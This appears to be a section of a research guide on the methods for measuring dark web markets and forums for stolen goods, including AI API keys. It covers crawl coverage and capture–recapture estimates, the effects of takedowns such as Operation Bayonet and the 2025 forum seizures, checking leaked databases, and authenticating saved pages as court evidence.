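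A fourth comparison is harder to assess because accounts of it differ. Bradley's 2019 thesis, *On the resilience of the Dark Net Market ecosystem*, used data that British police had extracted from the Silk Road 2 server. According to *Darknet Market Archives*, Bradley compared these data with crawls of the site and found that every crawl was incomplete, but that they tended to miss similar things and were still usable. Cuevas and colleagues say that the server data were partial and that Bradley used them as the basis for analysis rather than to validate crawls. Bradley's own summary mentions using them to study which buyers dealt with which vendors, and how a hack affected the site's users. The thesis therefore offers some support for using crawls to follow trends, but no figure for coverage.

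Copies still show a market's trend if every crawl misses the same share of listings. Suppose that a market grows from 1,000 listings to 2,000. If each crawl captures 60 per cent, the copies contain 600 listings and then 1,200, which correctly shows that the market doubled. If the crawler can't keep up with the growth and coverage falls to 40 per cent, the copies contain 600 and then 800, and the market seems to have grown by only a third. Hansa's growth in 2017 reduced the crawls' coverage in this way.

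### The Silk Road 2 study that found few drugs

Dolliver's *Evaluating drug trafficking on the Tor Network* (2015) shows how a bad crawl can mislead a researcher. Dolliver copied Silk Road 2 in August and September 2014 and found 1,834 listings, of which only 348 were for drugs. Dolliver concluded that Silk Road 2 was much smaller than its predecessor and no longer mainly a drug market.

The site itself displayed far higher totals. Dolliver concluded that the administrators had "grossly inflated" them to make the market look popular. Other people's copies contradicted this explanation, though it was plausible because market operators do lie to their users. In *A response to Dolliver's "Evaluating drug trafficking on the Tor Network"*, Aldridge and Décary-Hétu reported 6,411 drug listings from their own crawl in July 2014. They also cited Branwen's crawls, which had more than 3,200 in any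 week of September, when Dolliver was still collecting data. Grams, a search engine for dark web markets, had about 10,500 Silk Road 2 listings of all kinds in its index on a typical day between June and November.

Aldridge and Décary-Hétu conceded that their figures were not public when Dolliver wrote. But they argued that because Dolliver's results differed so sharply from everything known about Silk Road, Dolliver should have crawled the site again or checked some pages by hand before accusing the administrators of inventing listings. Soska and Christin, who had found many more sellers on the site, also suspected that the crawl was incomplete.

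Demant, Munksgaard and Branwen (2016), in *A replication and methodological critique*, repeated Dolliver's study with the same method on a different dataset. Their results differed too much for ordinary error to explain, and they blamed the method. They could not say exactly what had gone wrong because they did not have the original data. They asked researchers to share their datasets and to report how many pages they had downloaded and which errors had occurred.

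Comparing the copy with the site's own counters would have shown immediately that listings were missing. *Darknet Market Archives* recommends adding up the totals that a market displays for each category. If they come to 13,000 and the copy holds 1,300 listings, the copy is probably missing most of the site and may lean heavily towards a few categories. The counters can be false, but anyone who claims they are has to prove it.

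### Estimating what nobody saved

When a site has no counters, a researcher can estimate the total from the overlap between two crawls. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in a second catch carry the mark.

Suppose that one crawl saves 600 listings and another saves 500, and that 300 listings appear in both. The second crawl found 300 of the 600 listings that the first had saved, which is half. If it also found half of all the other listings, then its 500 are half of the total:

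600 × 500 ÷ 300 = 1,000.

Together the two crawls saved 800 different listings (600 + 500 − 300) out of about 1,000, so they missed about 200 and coverage is about 80 per cent.

The calculation assumes that every listing is equally easy to find. On Hansa, popular listings were easier to find than obscure ones. In that case, two crawls tend to catch the same popular listings, so the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too small. Listings that no page links to, like the "stealth" listings on Silk Road, are the extreme case because neither crawl can reach them. If the market has another 500 of these, the estimate remains 1,000, although the true total is 1,500.

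The estimate also assumes that nothing changes between the crawls. A market might always have 1,000 listings but replace a fifth of them between one crawl and the next. If the first crawl found 600 listings, 480 of them are still online for the second. The second crawl finds half of the market, or 500 listings, including 240 of those 480. The estimate is then 600 × 500 ÷ 240 = 1,250, which is 250 more listings than the market ever had at one time.

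Soska and Christin reduced the second problem by applying the method to reviews, which are dated. To estimate how many reviews existed on a given day, they ignored later reviews and used only crawls from the following 60 days, so that few of the older reviews would have disappeared. They estimated that a single crawl of Agora, which was often offline, captured less than half of the reviews. On other large markets, a first crawl often captured 60 per cent or more, and ten or more crawls raised coverage to about 90 per cent.

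Those percentages come from the Schnabel estimator, a version of capture–recapture for many crawls. When Cuevas and colleagues tested it on their simulated markets, where they knew the true totals, its average error was between 46 and 60 per cent. This is a reason to treat the 90 per cent figure with some caution, but it does not refute it, because the test counted listings instead of dated reviews and spaced the crawls much further apart.

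The simple two-crawl formula did better, with errors of 22 to 36 per cent. A third method, Jolly–Seber, allows for listings that come and go. Its error was 8 per cent with a fast crawler that returned every two weeks, and 50 per cent with a slow crawler on the same schedule. To choose between these methods, a researcher must already know whether coverage is good, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. Cuevas and colleagues suggest starting from the market's own counters where they exist, then using Jolly–Seber and the two-crawl formula to estimate the total if coverage were high or low.

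### An advertisement that lasts three days

Capture–recapture cannot recover advertisements that appear and vanish between crawls. The chance of saving one depends on how long it stays up. If a researcher crawls a market once a week, an offer that is online for three days has a 3 in 7 chance, or about 43 per cent, of being there on the day of the crawl. If the crawl then catches 54 per cent of pages, the chance that the copy contains the offer is

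3/7 × 0.54 ≈ 0.23, or about 23 per cent.

For every 23 such offers in the copy, the market probably had about 100. The same arithmetic gives the chance that a copy includes other offers, and the chance that a crawler that returns every day captures an offer.

| Time online | Chance of being saved by a weekly crawl | Chance of being saved by a daily crawl |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8% | 54% |
| 3 days | 23% | 90% |
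| 7 days | 54% | over 99% |
| 14 days | 79% | over 99% |

These figures are rough. The higher ones are probably too high because the calculation treats each crawl as an independent chance to capture a page, but if one crawl misses a page because nothing links to it, the next will miss it too. The lower ones may be slightly too low because the 54 per cent from Hansa already includes some listings that disappeared before the team could save them. The calculation also treats each crawl as instantaneous, although a full crawl of a large market can take days.

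The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how long the missing offers were online. If a weekly copy contains 23 offers that each lasted three days, the market probably had about 100, or about 300 if each lasted one day. A researcher can learn the typical lifetime by crawling one section of the market every few hours for a week or two, and use it to correct the counts from the weekly copies.

### Which corrections work for AI goods

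On a market that requires reviews, the review method still gives a reasonable estimate of what sellers of AI access earn, because buyers pay for each order even when many of them share one stolen key. The method cannot measure how many keys the sellers stole.

Bulk orders could account for a larger share of revenue than they did on Hansa, where ignoring them missed only 9 per cent. Someone stocking a relay might buy 50 accounts in one order and leave a single review. Before using the review method, a researcher should check whether the market shows quantities or a running total of sales. Some markets, such as AlphaBay, have displayed the number sold on each listing, which is better evidence than reviews.

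Cuevas and colleagues suggest that their loss factors can help set an upper bound for other markets with similar review habits. Multiplying an estimate for AI accounts by four would probably overshoot, however, because that factor reflects all of Hansa's trade, and the crawls caught digital goods much better than drugs. The crawls captured 77 per cent of digital goods listings, so the correction for missing listings would be about 1.3, compared with about 2.9 for cannabis.

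The review method mostly fails on forums and in chat channels. A market can tie each review to an order, but anyone, including the seller's friends, can praise a seller in a forum thread. Even on markets, vendors pad their reviews with false ones. A lack of replies doesn't show a lack of sales either, since a buyer who closed the deal in a private message has little reason to return to the thread. On Hansa in March 2017, multiplying review-based revenue by about 1.3 would have corrected for buyers who left no review. No seized database has yet provided such a ratio for forum threads or chat channels.

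Capture–recapture carries over better, because it needs only items a researcher can recognise in two copies. It can estimate how many advertisements for AI accounts a forum or public channel contained, if the researcher first groups reposts of the same offer so that they aren't counted separately. The estimate counts offers, some of them fake, and leaves out everything in private groups, just as it would leave out a market's unlinked listings.

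Trends in AI offers are especially easy to misread because AI companies can change how long an offer lasts. Suppose that sellers post 100 offers a month and leave each one up for three days, until the accounts are gone. A weekly crawl saves about 23 of them. If the companies then start cancelling stolen accounts sooner, and sellers withdraw each offer after a day, the same crawl saves about 8. The number of saved offers would fall by about two thirds, even though sellers were posting as many as before.

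## What takedowns destroy and what seized servers preserve

Many hidden services have gone offline before a researcher first tries to open them. Of the 6,816 addresses that Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela and colleagues gathered as starting points for their crawler, 5,659 (83 per cent) did not answer. This shows how quickly a list of links goes out of date, although it does not give the rate at which sites disappear, because the age of the addresses is unknown. The same team trained a program to sort sites by topic, using a collection of about 10,000 labelled sites from 2017. Most of those sites had since gone offline, and the team could use the collection only because its makers had kept copies of many of the pages.

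A site that does not respond may still be running at a mirror, a copy at a different address. About 19 per cent of the distinct sites in the study had at least one mirror, and two had more than 1,100 each. A researcher should look for mirrors before recording a closure, but some mirrors may be fakes. The team found 1,409 mirrors with a changed Bitcoin address, and one explanation the team offers is that scammers were impersonating the original site.

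Dark web markets have lasted roughly a year on average, though Hansa lasted 22 months and Silk Road more than two and a half years. The large forums that police acted against in 2025 were older. Cracked had run for almost seven years, XSS for about seven, and Nulled for at least eight. Seizing a forum that old can remove far more history than closing a typical market.

### Operation Bayonet

In 2017 the FBI and the Dutch police closed the markets AlphaBay and then Hansa, an order meant to drive users from the first to the second. *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) describes the steps. A tip about the location of Hansa's server led to an investigation of about a year, which ended with the administrators' arrest in Germany. Police copied the servers in Lithuania, and on 20 June the Dutch police began running the market themselves.

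On 5 July the FBI took AlphaBay offline without announcing it. AlphaBay's users could not tell what had happened, and many moved to Hansa. On 20 July the Dutch police closed Hansa and revealed that they had been in control of it. The FBI then admitted its part in closing AlphaBay.

While they ran Hansa, the Dutch police turned off the encryption of private messages, which let them read buyers' street addresses. They also made the site store passwords as plain text, according to van de Laarschot and van Wegberg (2021), in *Risky Business?*

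On a market for AI accounts, the same operation would produce different evidence. Buyers don't need to give a street address, but sellers have to deliver the login or key, often in a private message. If police could read those messages, they could tell the AI company which accounts to close and perhaps which customers to warn.

### Vendors who started again

Van Wegberg and Verburgh looked for the displaced vendors on Dream Market, which became the largest market after the operation. They had copied its forum every day since January 2014. In early 2017 about 20 new users registered there each day, but from July the number rose to more than 60, and on some days to 180.

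Between 1 July and 1 September, 220 new vendors registered. The researchers searched for each of them by username and PGP key in Grams, the search engine for dark web markets. Customers use a vendor's PGP key, a public encryption key, to send private messages, and a vendor who keeps the same key on several markets can prove that the accounts belong to the same person. Half of the new vendors came from AlphaBay, 2 per cent from Hansa and 8 per cent from both. The other 40 per cent had no traceable history.

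Among the 131 vendors with a known past, two thirds had kept both their name and their key. Twenty per cent had changed only the key, 8 per cent only the name and 6 per cent both. A few who had changed both were still identifiable because they had made mistakes, such as registering the new key with an old email address. Others may have changed both without such a mistake, and would then be among the 40 per cent who looked new.

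The timing supports this explanation. Arrivals from AlphaBay rose steeply after 5 July and levelled off later in the month, while vendors with no known history became more common from about 22 July, just after the police revealed that they had run Hansa. Van Wegberg and Verburgh conclude that many vendors gave up their reputations to escape. But they do not compare the 40 per cent with the share of unknown vendors in an ordinary month, so some of these vendors may have been real beginners.

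The small number of arrivals from Hansa is weaker evidence than it seems. Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg counted 1,733 Hansa vendors with at least one sale or review, while the US attorney general put AlphaBay's vendors at more than 40,000. The two counts may use different definitions, but on these figures Hansa had only about 4 per cent of the two markets' vendors. Few Hansa vendors would have appeared on Dream Market even if they had all behaved like AlphaBay's.

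In an archive, a vendor who changes both name and key looks like two people, an experienced seller who quits and a beginner with no reviews. A study of vendor careers would then find too many sellers and too many short careers. A seller known for AI accounts that stop working after a day could also use a police operation as a reason to start again with a clean profile.

### What the Hansa database lacked

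The seized database also had gaps. Hansa numbered its records in sequence, so Cuevas and colleagues could compare the count of records they had with the highest record number.

| Type of record | Records found | Highest number | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listings | 123,143 | 123,969 | 0.7% |
| Reviews | 258,184 | 260,853 | 1.0% |
| Users | 419,323 | 432,287 | 3.0% |
| Orders | 312,128 | 589,038 | 47.0% |
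| Payments | 1,686,919 | 1,715,485 | 1.7% |

Orders were the worst affected because Hansa deleted them after 180 days unless the vendor chose a longer period. Police recovered some deleted orders from the administrators' old backups, so the order records are nearly complete for some periods and absent for others. A researcher who plotted them without knowing this would see sales appear to collapse and recover several times.

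Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg filled the gaps with reviews, counting each review as an order if the order record was missing. They reconstructed 75,236 of the 112,046 orders for digital goods this way, about two thirds. The resulting count is a minimum. Cuevas and colleagues instead used the payment records, which were almost complete from January 2016.

The two teams calculated different revenues from the same database, about $33 million and $50 million, partly because they covered different dates. Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg left out everything after 20 June 2017, when the police took over Hansa, because sales then surged and experienced vendors arriving from AlphaBay looked like beginners in Hansa's records.

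The database nevertheless held much that no crawler could have saved, including 19,238 bitcoin addresses to which vendors had withdrawn their earnings. A commercial tracing service linked about 14 per cent of these to known services such as exchanges, which may hold a customer's name. Of the 23 most successful sellers of digital goods, 11 had carelessly sent earnings straight to a mainstream exchange or a hosted wallet, compared with about 5 per cent of the least experienced vendors on the market. If sellers of AI accounts behave similarly, investigators could use a seized payment table to identify some of them even when most of the order records are gone.

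### The forum seizures of 2025 and 2026

Police in several countries closed Cracked and Nulled, two forums that traded in stolen logins and hacking tools, between 28 and 30 January 2025. Euro Security's *Law enforcement authorities take down the two largest cybercrime forums* (2025), which reproduces a statement by German prosecutors and police, reports that the forums also offered AI-based tools for finding security flaws and that members shared methods for writing personalised phishing messages with AI. Police seized 17 servers and 12 domains. According to the statement, they secured email addresses, IP addresses and communication histories from more than 10 million user accounts.

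Cracked was back under a new domain about two months later. According to SC Media's *Cracked cybercrime forum reemerges*, its administrators said that they had restored it from a backup made days before the seizure, and that police could not read the seized server because it was encrypted. This contradicts the German account, which is more believable because the administrators had an obvious reason to reassure their members and the German statement describes the data as the basis for further investigations.

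The post counts shown on the restored Cracked forum need careful interpretation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cracked and Nulled Marketplaces Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports more than 28 million posts on Cracked. In April 2025 the new site displayed 36.24 million, according to Daily Security Review's *Hacker Forum ‘Cracked’ Resurfaces Online After FBI Seizure in Global Cybercrime Operation* (2025). Members can hardly have written eight million posts in the days after the relaunch, so the two totals probably count different things or come from different dates.

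The next large forum was XSS, which operated in Russian and had more than 50,000 members. CyberScoop (2025) reported that on 22 July 2025, after a four-year French investigation, Ukrainian authorities arrested its alleged administrator in Kyiv, and French and Europol officials seized its domain. Europol said it would analyse the seized data for use in other investigations, according to The Stack.

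Hackread's *Cybercrime Forum XSS Returns on Mirror and Dark Web* (2025) reports that XSS was working again at its mirror and .onion addresses a day after police seized its domain, and that those addresses had never displayed the police notice. Another forum, Exploit, went offline the same week, and heise online's *Cybercrime hotspot XSS* records a rumour that police had arrested everyone at once. But members were discussing the arrest on Exploit by 3 August, so it would have been wrong to record the outage as a second seizure.

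XSS then moved to a new Tor address. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the new administrator dismissed the old moderators, members found their balances at zero, and registration required a deposit. Most former members seemed to be staying away. They believed the police had years of their private messages, and one wrote that investigators had a full backup of the forum. That was a member's opinion, not an official inventory. A year later the forum was still online but less trusted, according to SC Media's *Major Russian-language cybercrime forum XSS.is shut down, alleged admin arrested* (2026).

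BreachForums has closed and returned so often that its name no longer identifies a single site. It went offline in April 2025, and an administrator called this a voluntary suspension prompted by a flaw in the forum's software (TechNadu, *After ‘Patched Vulnerability’ in MyBB, BreachForums is Reportedly Back*). By June many members had moved to a rival, DarkForums, and the security company ZeroFox expected many to stay there (*BreachForums and Notorious Actors Announce Re-emergence*, 2025).

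In July BreachForums returned with 7.3 million posts and 340,000 accounts, including private messages and reputations, according to Red Hot Cyber's *BreachForums is back online!* (2025). After another FBI shutdown, a moderator announced on 20 October that the team had restored a full backup and rebuilt the escrow system (Red Hot Cyber, 2025).

Sites can also vanish because police seize the servers that host them. *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Dutch police took dozens of servers from a company that allegedly rented them to criminal groups, and obtained information on more than 3,000 customers. If several unrelated shops for AI accounts go offline on the same day, a shared host is a more likely explanation than separate decisions to close.

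Police let academics analyse Hansa's database under supervision, but the American and German statements on Cracked and Nulled mention only investigations and prosecutions. Researchers who want the lost pages of these forums must rely on earlier crawls, the restored sites or leaks.

### A fall in trade, a move or a lost login

After a takedown, the number of listings counted usually falls. Sellers may have stopped or moved to a site outside the study, or the crawler may have lost access to a site that is still running.

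Lost access is the easiest explanation to test. The researcher opens the site by hand with a second account, tries its known mirrors, and searches the newest saved pages for login forms. In 2025, a crawler that visited only the main domain of XSS would have recorded a closure while the .onion address still worked. Later that year, a crawler using an old account would have found nothing on the relaunched forum, because members had to register again.

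To detect a move, a researcher needs copies of the likely destinations from before the takedown. Van Wegberg and Verburgh knew the usual rate of registrations on Dream Market, so they could see that it had tripled. The market's user pages also showed registration dates, which let them count arrivals even for days when a crawl had failed. Matching names and keys can then show where the arrivals came from.

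Even in normal times, matching by PGP key alone would have missed about three in ten of the Hansa vendors known to have traded elsewhere. Hansa let vendors import their ratings from other markets, and 908 had done so. Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg searched for these vendors' PGP keys in the Grams database and found 643 of them (71 per cent) on another market.

Suppose that police close a market with 100 sellers of AI accounts. Another market had 50 such sellers before the closure and has 110 afterwards, and 36 of the 60 new ones have a key from the closed market. At least 36 sellers moved, and at most 60. If the matching works as well as it did for Hansa, the best estimate is

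36 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 51.

About 49 sellers would then remain unaccounted for. They may have quit or be selling on a site or messaging app outside the study. Vendors frightened by a police operation are more likely to change their keys, so the true number who moved could be closer to 60.

A fall in trade is the hardest explanation to prove, because the researcher has to rule out the others across all the important sites. Soska and Christin added up sales on many markets and found that the total rose after both Silk Road takedowns. A lasting fall is more plausible when police also arrest the sellers. The operation against the drug market Archetyp in June 2025 targeted its moderators and leading vendors as well as its administrator and servers, according to Eurojust. Even then, the researcher should wait several months before judging, since vendors may return slowly. Van Wegberg and Verburgh warn that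 their two-month window may have caught only the first effects of Operation Bayonet.

The count can also fall because an AI company cancels stolen accounts faster. Comparing offers of other goods on the same sites can help separate this from the effect of a takedown. If offers of AI accounts fall everywhere while offers of stolen streaming accounts hold steady, the AI company's action is the more likely cause. If both kinds fall on one site and rise on another, the sellers have probably moved. A move to a messaging app leaves fewer traces, because sellers there may not publish a PGP key. However, sellers who want to keep their customers have to tell them where to go, so the last saved copy of a seller's profile may name the new channel.

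### Leaked forum databases

Hackers sometimes publish a forum's database, which gives researchers private records that police have not shared. In December 2026 a rival forum broke into a recent version of BreachForums and released its data. Have I Been Pwned's *BreachForums (2026) Data Breach* (2026), an entry on a site where people can check whether leaks include their details, lists usernames, scrambled passwords, posts and private messages among the leaked data. The 711,000 email addresses it counts are not all members' addresses, because some belong to people whose details appeared in posts or messages. Many of those people may be victims.

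A leaked database can support conclusions about a whole forum even if a few of its records are false. According to SC Media, an analysis of a leaked XSS database found that members were busiest between 09:00 and 13:00 UTC, which is noon to 4 p.m. in Moscow, and that the most active trading sections dealt in software flaws, malware and access to company networks. But a single false record could be decisive if the question is whether one member sold one stolen API key.

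The people who leak a database may have reasons to alter it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *BreachForums cybercrime site hacked, attackers leak 711,000 email addresses*, describes the December leak as part of a contest for prestige between BreachForums and another forum, Breached. A rival could add messages that make the administrators look like informers, or delete its own members' records. TechNadu similarly cautioned that investigators might struggle to tell real criminal activity from planted material in the restored BreachForums archive.

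Branwen's test is to look in the leaked data for an account opened before the leak. Finding one can show that the data came from the real forum, but not that every record is genuine. The next step is to compare the leaked posts with an earlier crawl. Any difference in a post's text, author or time needs an explanation. If the forum numbers its posts in order, a post with a higher number should also have a later date, so a false post added afterwards may break the sequence. But ordinary deletions leave unused numbers, and a careful forger could use one.

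Private messages in a leak cannot be checked against a crawl, because crawlers never collected them. They are the most valuable part of a leak for anyone studying AI accounts, because sellers may hand over the keys in them. Stronger confirmation would have to come from a separate source, such as the police's copy, a message saved by the other party, or an AI company's record that the key existed and that someone misused it at the time.

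Restoring a forum from a backup can make old posts look new. XSS began in 2018 from a partial backup of DaMaGeLaB, a forum that ran from 2004 to 2017, so a copy of XSS may contain posts older than the site. Anyone who combines copies of several versions of a forum has to remove repeated posts and sort the rest by original date. Otherwise, an advertisement for AI accounts could count as a new offer each time the forum returns, long after the accounts have stopped working.

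## Making a saved page stand up in court

A lawyer who offers a saved page as evidence may be making any of four claims: that nobody has altered the file since the capture, that the site displayed this content on the stated date, that a particular person wrote it, and that what it says is true. Each claim needs its own proof. For example, an advertisement for stolen AI accounts may be perfectly preserved even though an impostor wrote it or its real author lied.

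| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unaltered | Hash, trusted timestamp, chain of custody | Whether the page was genuine when the collector hashed it |
| The site showed this content | Web archive file, capture log, the collector's testimony, a second copy from someone else | Who posted it |
| A particular person wrote it | Seized devices, private keys, payment and connection records | Whether the statement is true |
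| The statement is true | Test purchase, AI company's logs, the victim's records | Whether the seller knew that the goods were stolen |

### Recording and sealing a capture

An ordinary saved page contains little beyond what the server sent for display. WARC, the standard file format for web archives, also stores the crawler's request and the server's full response in separate records, including headers that a browser does not display. The records carry the page's address, the time of capture and usually a hash of the contents. Replay software can later show the page much as it looked, provided the crawler saved the images and other files.

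Anyone with the right software can change a price inside a WARC file and recalculate the hashes stored there, so investigators compute a hash of the whole file and keep it separately. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash whatever the size of the file.

A dishonest collector could still replace both the file and the separate hash. A trusted timestamp guards against this. The collector sends only the hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and digitally signs the result. Anyone can check that signature years later. The timestamp proves that the file existed by the stated time, but not that the page came from the site, because a collector could forge a page and then have it timestamped.

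The capture log fills part of that gap by recording which address the collector visited, when, with which account and software, and what went wrong. The chain of custody covers what happened to the file afterwards. If a drive spent a month in an unlocked drawer, a matching timestamped hash still shows that the file has not changed. Without a hash, the defence could reasonably ask whether someone had altered it.

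### One advertisement, two years later

Suppose that an analyst at a security company finds this invented advertisement on a dark web forum on 14 October 2024:

> 40 API keys for a leading AI model, taken last week from a software company. $300 each, escrow accepted.

The forum shows the time of the post as "yesterday, 23:40". The analyst checks that the computer's clock is right and notes the forum's .onion address, its time zone setting and the account used to log in. At 14:02 UTC a crawler saves the thread, the seller's profile and the seller's public PGP key in one WARC file. The analyst also takes a screenshot, which is easier to show a jury. At 14:09 the analyst computes the file's hash, and at 14:11 a timestamping authority signs the hash. The analyst puts one copy of the file in write-protected storage and works only on another.

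In January 2025 the company gives the police a copy. An officer recomputes the hash, finds that it matches, and signs the custody record. The forum closes in March. Police arrest a suspect in 2026, and the trial opens in October. The prosecution gives the defence the whole WARC file, not just the screenshot, early enough for an expert to examine it.

The timestamp is strong evidence that nobody has altered the file since 14:11 on the day of the capture. The court depends on the analyst and the log to establish that nobody altered it in the nine minutes before that, and that the page came from the forum. The capture shows when the advertisement was online. The time of posting is less certain, because it depends on the forum's clock and on whether the seller edited the post. The prosecution has not yet shown who the seller was or whether the keys existed.

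### Datasets without pages, and pages without a second copy

Most text-only research datasets would fail early in this process. They contain text that a program extracted from the pages, as in the XIN collection of forum posts. If the program put one price in a thousand in the wrong column, a study of average prices would hardly change. But a trial about one sale might depend on one of those misplaced prices, and nobody could check it without the original page. A hash of the dataset can show that the release is unaltered, but not that the extraction was correct.

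The parties can often check a suspicious capture of a clear web page against the Wayback Machine, the public collection of web pages kept by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit with no stake in the case. A .onion page usually has no such second copy, because the Archive's crawlers visit the clear web and would not get past a market's login page or CAPTCHA.

A Tor connection shows the analyst that they reached the right forum, but the server does not sign the page itself, so the connection cannot prove to anyone else that the saved page came from there. A second crawl by an unrelated researcher would help, as would the seized server.

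Some sellers sign their announcements with a PGP key, which makes the message better evidence than the page around it. Anyone can check the signature years later, and changing a word of the message makes it invalid. The signature shows that someone with the private key signed the text, even if the copy comes from an untrustworthy source. It does not show where or when the message appeared.

### What American courts require

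Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the item is what the party claims. The jury then decides whether to believe that claim.

In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, considered Wayback Machine copies of websites registered to Fabio Gasperini, whom prosecutors accused of running a network of hijacked computers. The Internet Archive's office manager explained how the Archive captures and preserves pages, and compared the exhibits with its records. The court held that this testimony was enough to authenticate the copies. In an earlier civil case, *Novak v. Tucows*, it had upheld the exclusion of similar copies because no witness had explained where they came from. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *Gone but Not Forgotten*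 (2018), some courts accept archived pages without a witness, but more often an archive employee has to testify.

When the pages come from a private crawl, the analyst who ran it is the witness who authenticates them. Since December 2017, the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a written certificate to replace live testimony in many cases. Rule 902(13) covers records produced by an electronic process, if a qualified person certifies that the process gives accurate results. Joseph, in *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, suggests using it for pages from the Wayback Machine. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, if a qualified person certifies that the copy matches the original, normally by comparing their hashes.

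Rule 902(14) suits a seized server, because police can hash the disk. An analyst who crawls a live forum has no hash of the operator's original to compare. A Rule 902(14) certificate can then show only that the exhibit matches the analyst's first file, and the analyst needs a Rule 902(13) certificate or live testimony to authenticate the capture itself.

Neither certificate proves authorship. The committee notes in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2016) give the example of a web page with a defamatory statement. A certificate may establish that the page is authentic, but the defendant can still object that someone else posted the statement.

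The Second Circuit decided *United States v. Zhyltsou* (2014), better known as *United States v. Vayner*, on the question of who had created a web page. Prosecutors accused Aliaksandr Zhyltsou of sending a forged birth certificate from a Gmail address that began with "azmadeuz". The main evidence that he used the address came from the forgery's recipient, who had admitted to several frauds. Prosecutors then produced a profile from VK, a Russian social network, that showed Zhyltsou's name, photograph and workplaces and gave "Azmadeuz" as his Skype name. The agent who presented it had used VK only to view that page, and did not know whether the site checked its users' identities.

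The appeals court set aside the conviction. Zhyltsou did not dispute that the page contained information about him, but nothing showed that he had created it. The witness and probably others knew the same facts, and some of them might have had reasons to make a false profile. The judges compared the page to a flyer found on the street, which a court would not attribute to someone just because it was written in that person's name. They declined to say what evidence would have been enough.

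The Second Circuit noted that the contents of a page can sometimes identify its author if they concern something few people know. An advertisement that included part of a stolen API key, for example, would point to someone who had seen the key. The seller's name and writing style are weaker evidence because any forum member could copy them.

### When the words themselves are evidence

Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court that a party uses to prove that the statement is true. American courts exclude it unless an exception applies. The invented advertisement contains both an offer and a claim about theft, and the rule applies differently to each.

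"$300 each" is an offer, not a statement of fact. In *United States v. Encarnacion-Lafontaine*, the court easily rejected a hearsay objection to threatening messages because the prosecution was not trying to prove that they were true. By the same reasoning, prosecutors could use the advertisement to show that someone offered keys for sale. "Taken last week from a software company" is hearsay if prosecutors use it to prove the theft, unless they can show that the defendant wrote it, because a party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side uses it. The trial judge in *Vayner* had admitted the Skype name on that basis, assuming that Zhyltsou had created the page.

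Researchers count buyers' reviews to estimate sales, but the reviews are difficult to use at trial. If an anonymous buyer writes that the API keys worked, no lawyer can question that buyer. Order records from a seized database usually avoid this problem if the site's software generated them automatically.

The hearsay rules once admitted statements in authentic documents at least 20 years old, but that exception now covers only documents prepared before 1998, so a newer saved page will not become admissible with age. The rule-makers narrowed the exception because they feared it would let in large amounts of unreliable electronic material.

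### Linking a pseudonym to a person

Prosecutors have used forum pages both to find suspects and to support other evidence. In the Silk Road case, investigators searched the clear web for early mentions of the market and found posts from January 2011 by a user called altoid. That October, altoid advertised for a programmer and asked applicants to write to an email address containing Ross Ulbricht's full name. The posts gave investigators a suspect, but the stronger evidence was Ulbricht's laptop, which FBI agents seized in October 2013 while he was logged in to the market as its administrator. It also contained a journal, chat logs and the ledger of commissions.

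Ulbricht's defence admitted that he had created Silk Road but argued that he had soon handed it over to others. A saved page can't disprove this, because several people can use one account in turn. A forum seller's account can also change hands if the owner sells it or someone steals it.

Investigators identified Gal Vallerius, a Dream Market moderator who called himself OxyMonster, in a similar way. OxyMonster's public profile displayed a bitcoin address for tips, and investigators traced most of the payments out of it to accounts Vallerius controlled on an exchange service. They also compared OxyMonster's posts with Vallerius's social media accounts and found that both used "cheers" and double exclamation marks. Many people write that way, so this was weak evidence by itself. When Vallerius flew to the United States in August 2017, border officers searched his laptop and found login details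 for Dream Market and a PGP key labelled OxyMonster. He pleaded guilty, so no jury decided how much the saved pages proved.

Private messages can reveal more than public posts. The FBI's affidavit against Conor Fitzpatrick, who ran BreachForums as pompompurin, drew on the seized database of an earlier forum, RaidForums. In a private message there, pompompurin had mentioned an email address containing Fitzpatrick's name.

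A case against someone selling AI access would need similar links. The most useful might be a laptop containing the advertised keys, payments that lead to a named account, or an AI company's record that the seller tested the keys from a home connection.

### The Berkeley Protocol

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, published in 2020 by the UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley, sets out how to collect online material so that a court can rely on it. It was written mainly for war crimes and human rights cases and does not bind courts, but most of it applies equally well to a dark web forum.

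For each item, the collector should save the web address, the page's source code, a full capture with the date and time, any embedded files, and surrounding material such as comments. The collector should then compute a hash and record who made the capture, the IP address they used, and any false identity they used. Investigators keep one copy untouched and analyse another. To verify an item, they examine its source and the file's technical features, and check whether the content fits other evidence.

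Under the Protocol, investigators should also test competing explanations and collect no more than they need. These aims can conflict. Copying only one seller's threads collects data about fewer uninvolved people than copying the whole forum, but it could miss a complaint that an impostor had been using the seller's name.

### The defence's right to test seized data

When evidence comes from a platform's own servers, the defence usually has no public copy to compare it with, and the police may refuse to explain how they got it. The EU Court of Justice dealt with such a case in April 2024, involving EncroChat, a service that sold encrypted phones. French police had broken into the system in 2020 and copied users' messages, but France kept details of the method secret. German prosecutors then obtained messages of users in Germany through European Investigation Orders, which EU countries use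 to request evidence from each other.

The court held that prosecutors did not need to go to a judge before requesting data that France already had, if German law would let them obtain such data in a purely domestic case. Whether the data were intact was to be assessed after the German authorities received them. But a criminal court must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact.

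A court might have to exclude a database message only if it is the sole link between the seller and the stolen keys and the defence has no fair chance to examine the data. If the seller's laptop and payments already prove the sale, the court could probably keep the message even if the defence cannot fully test it.

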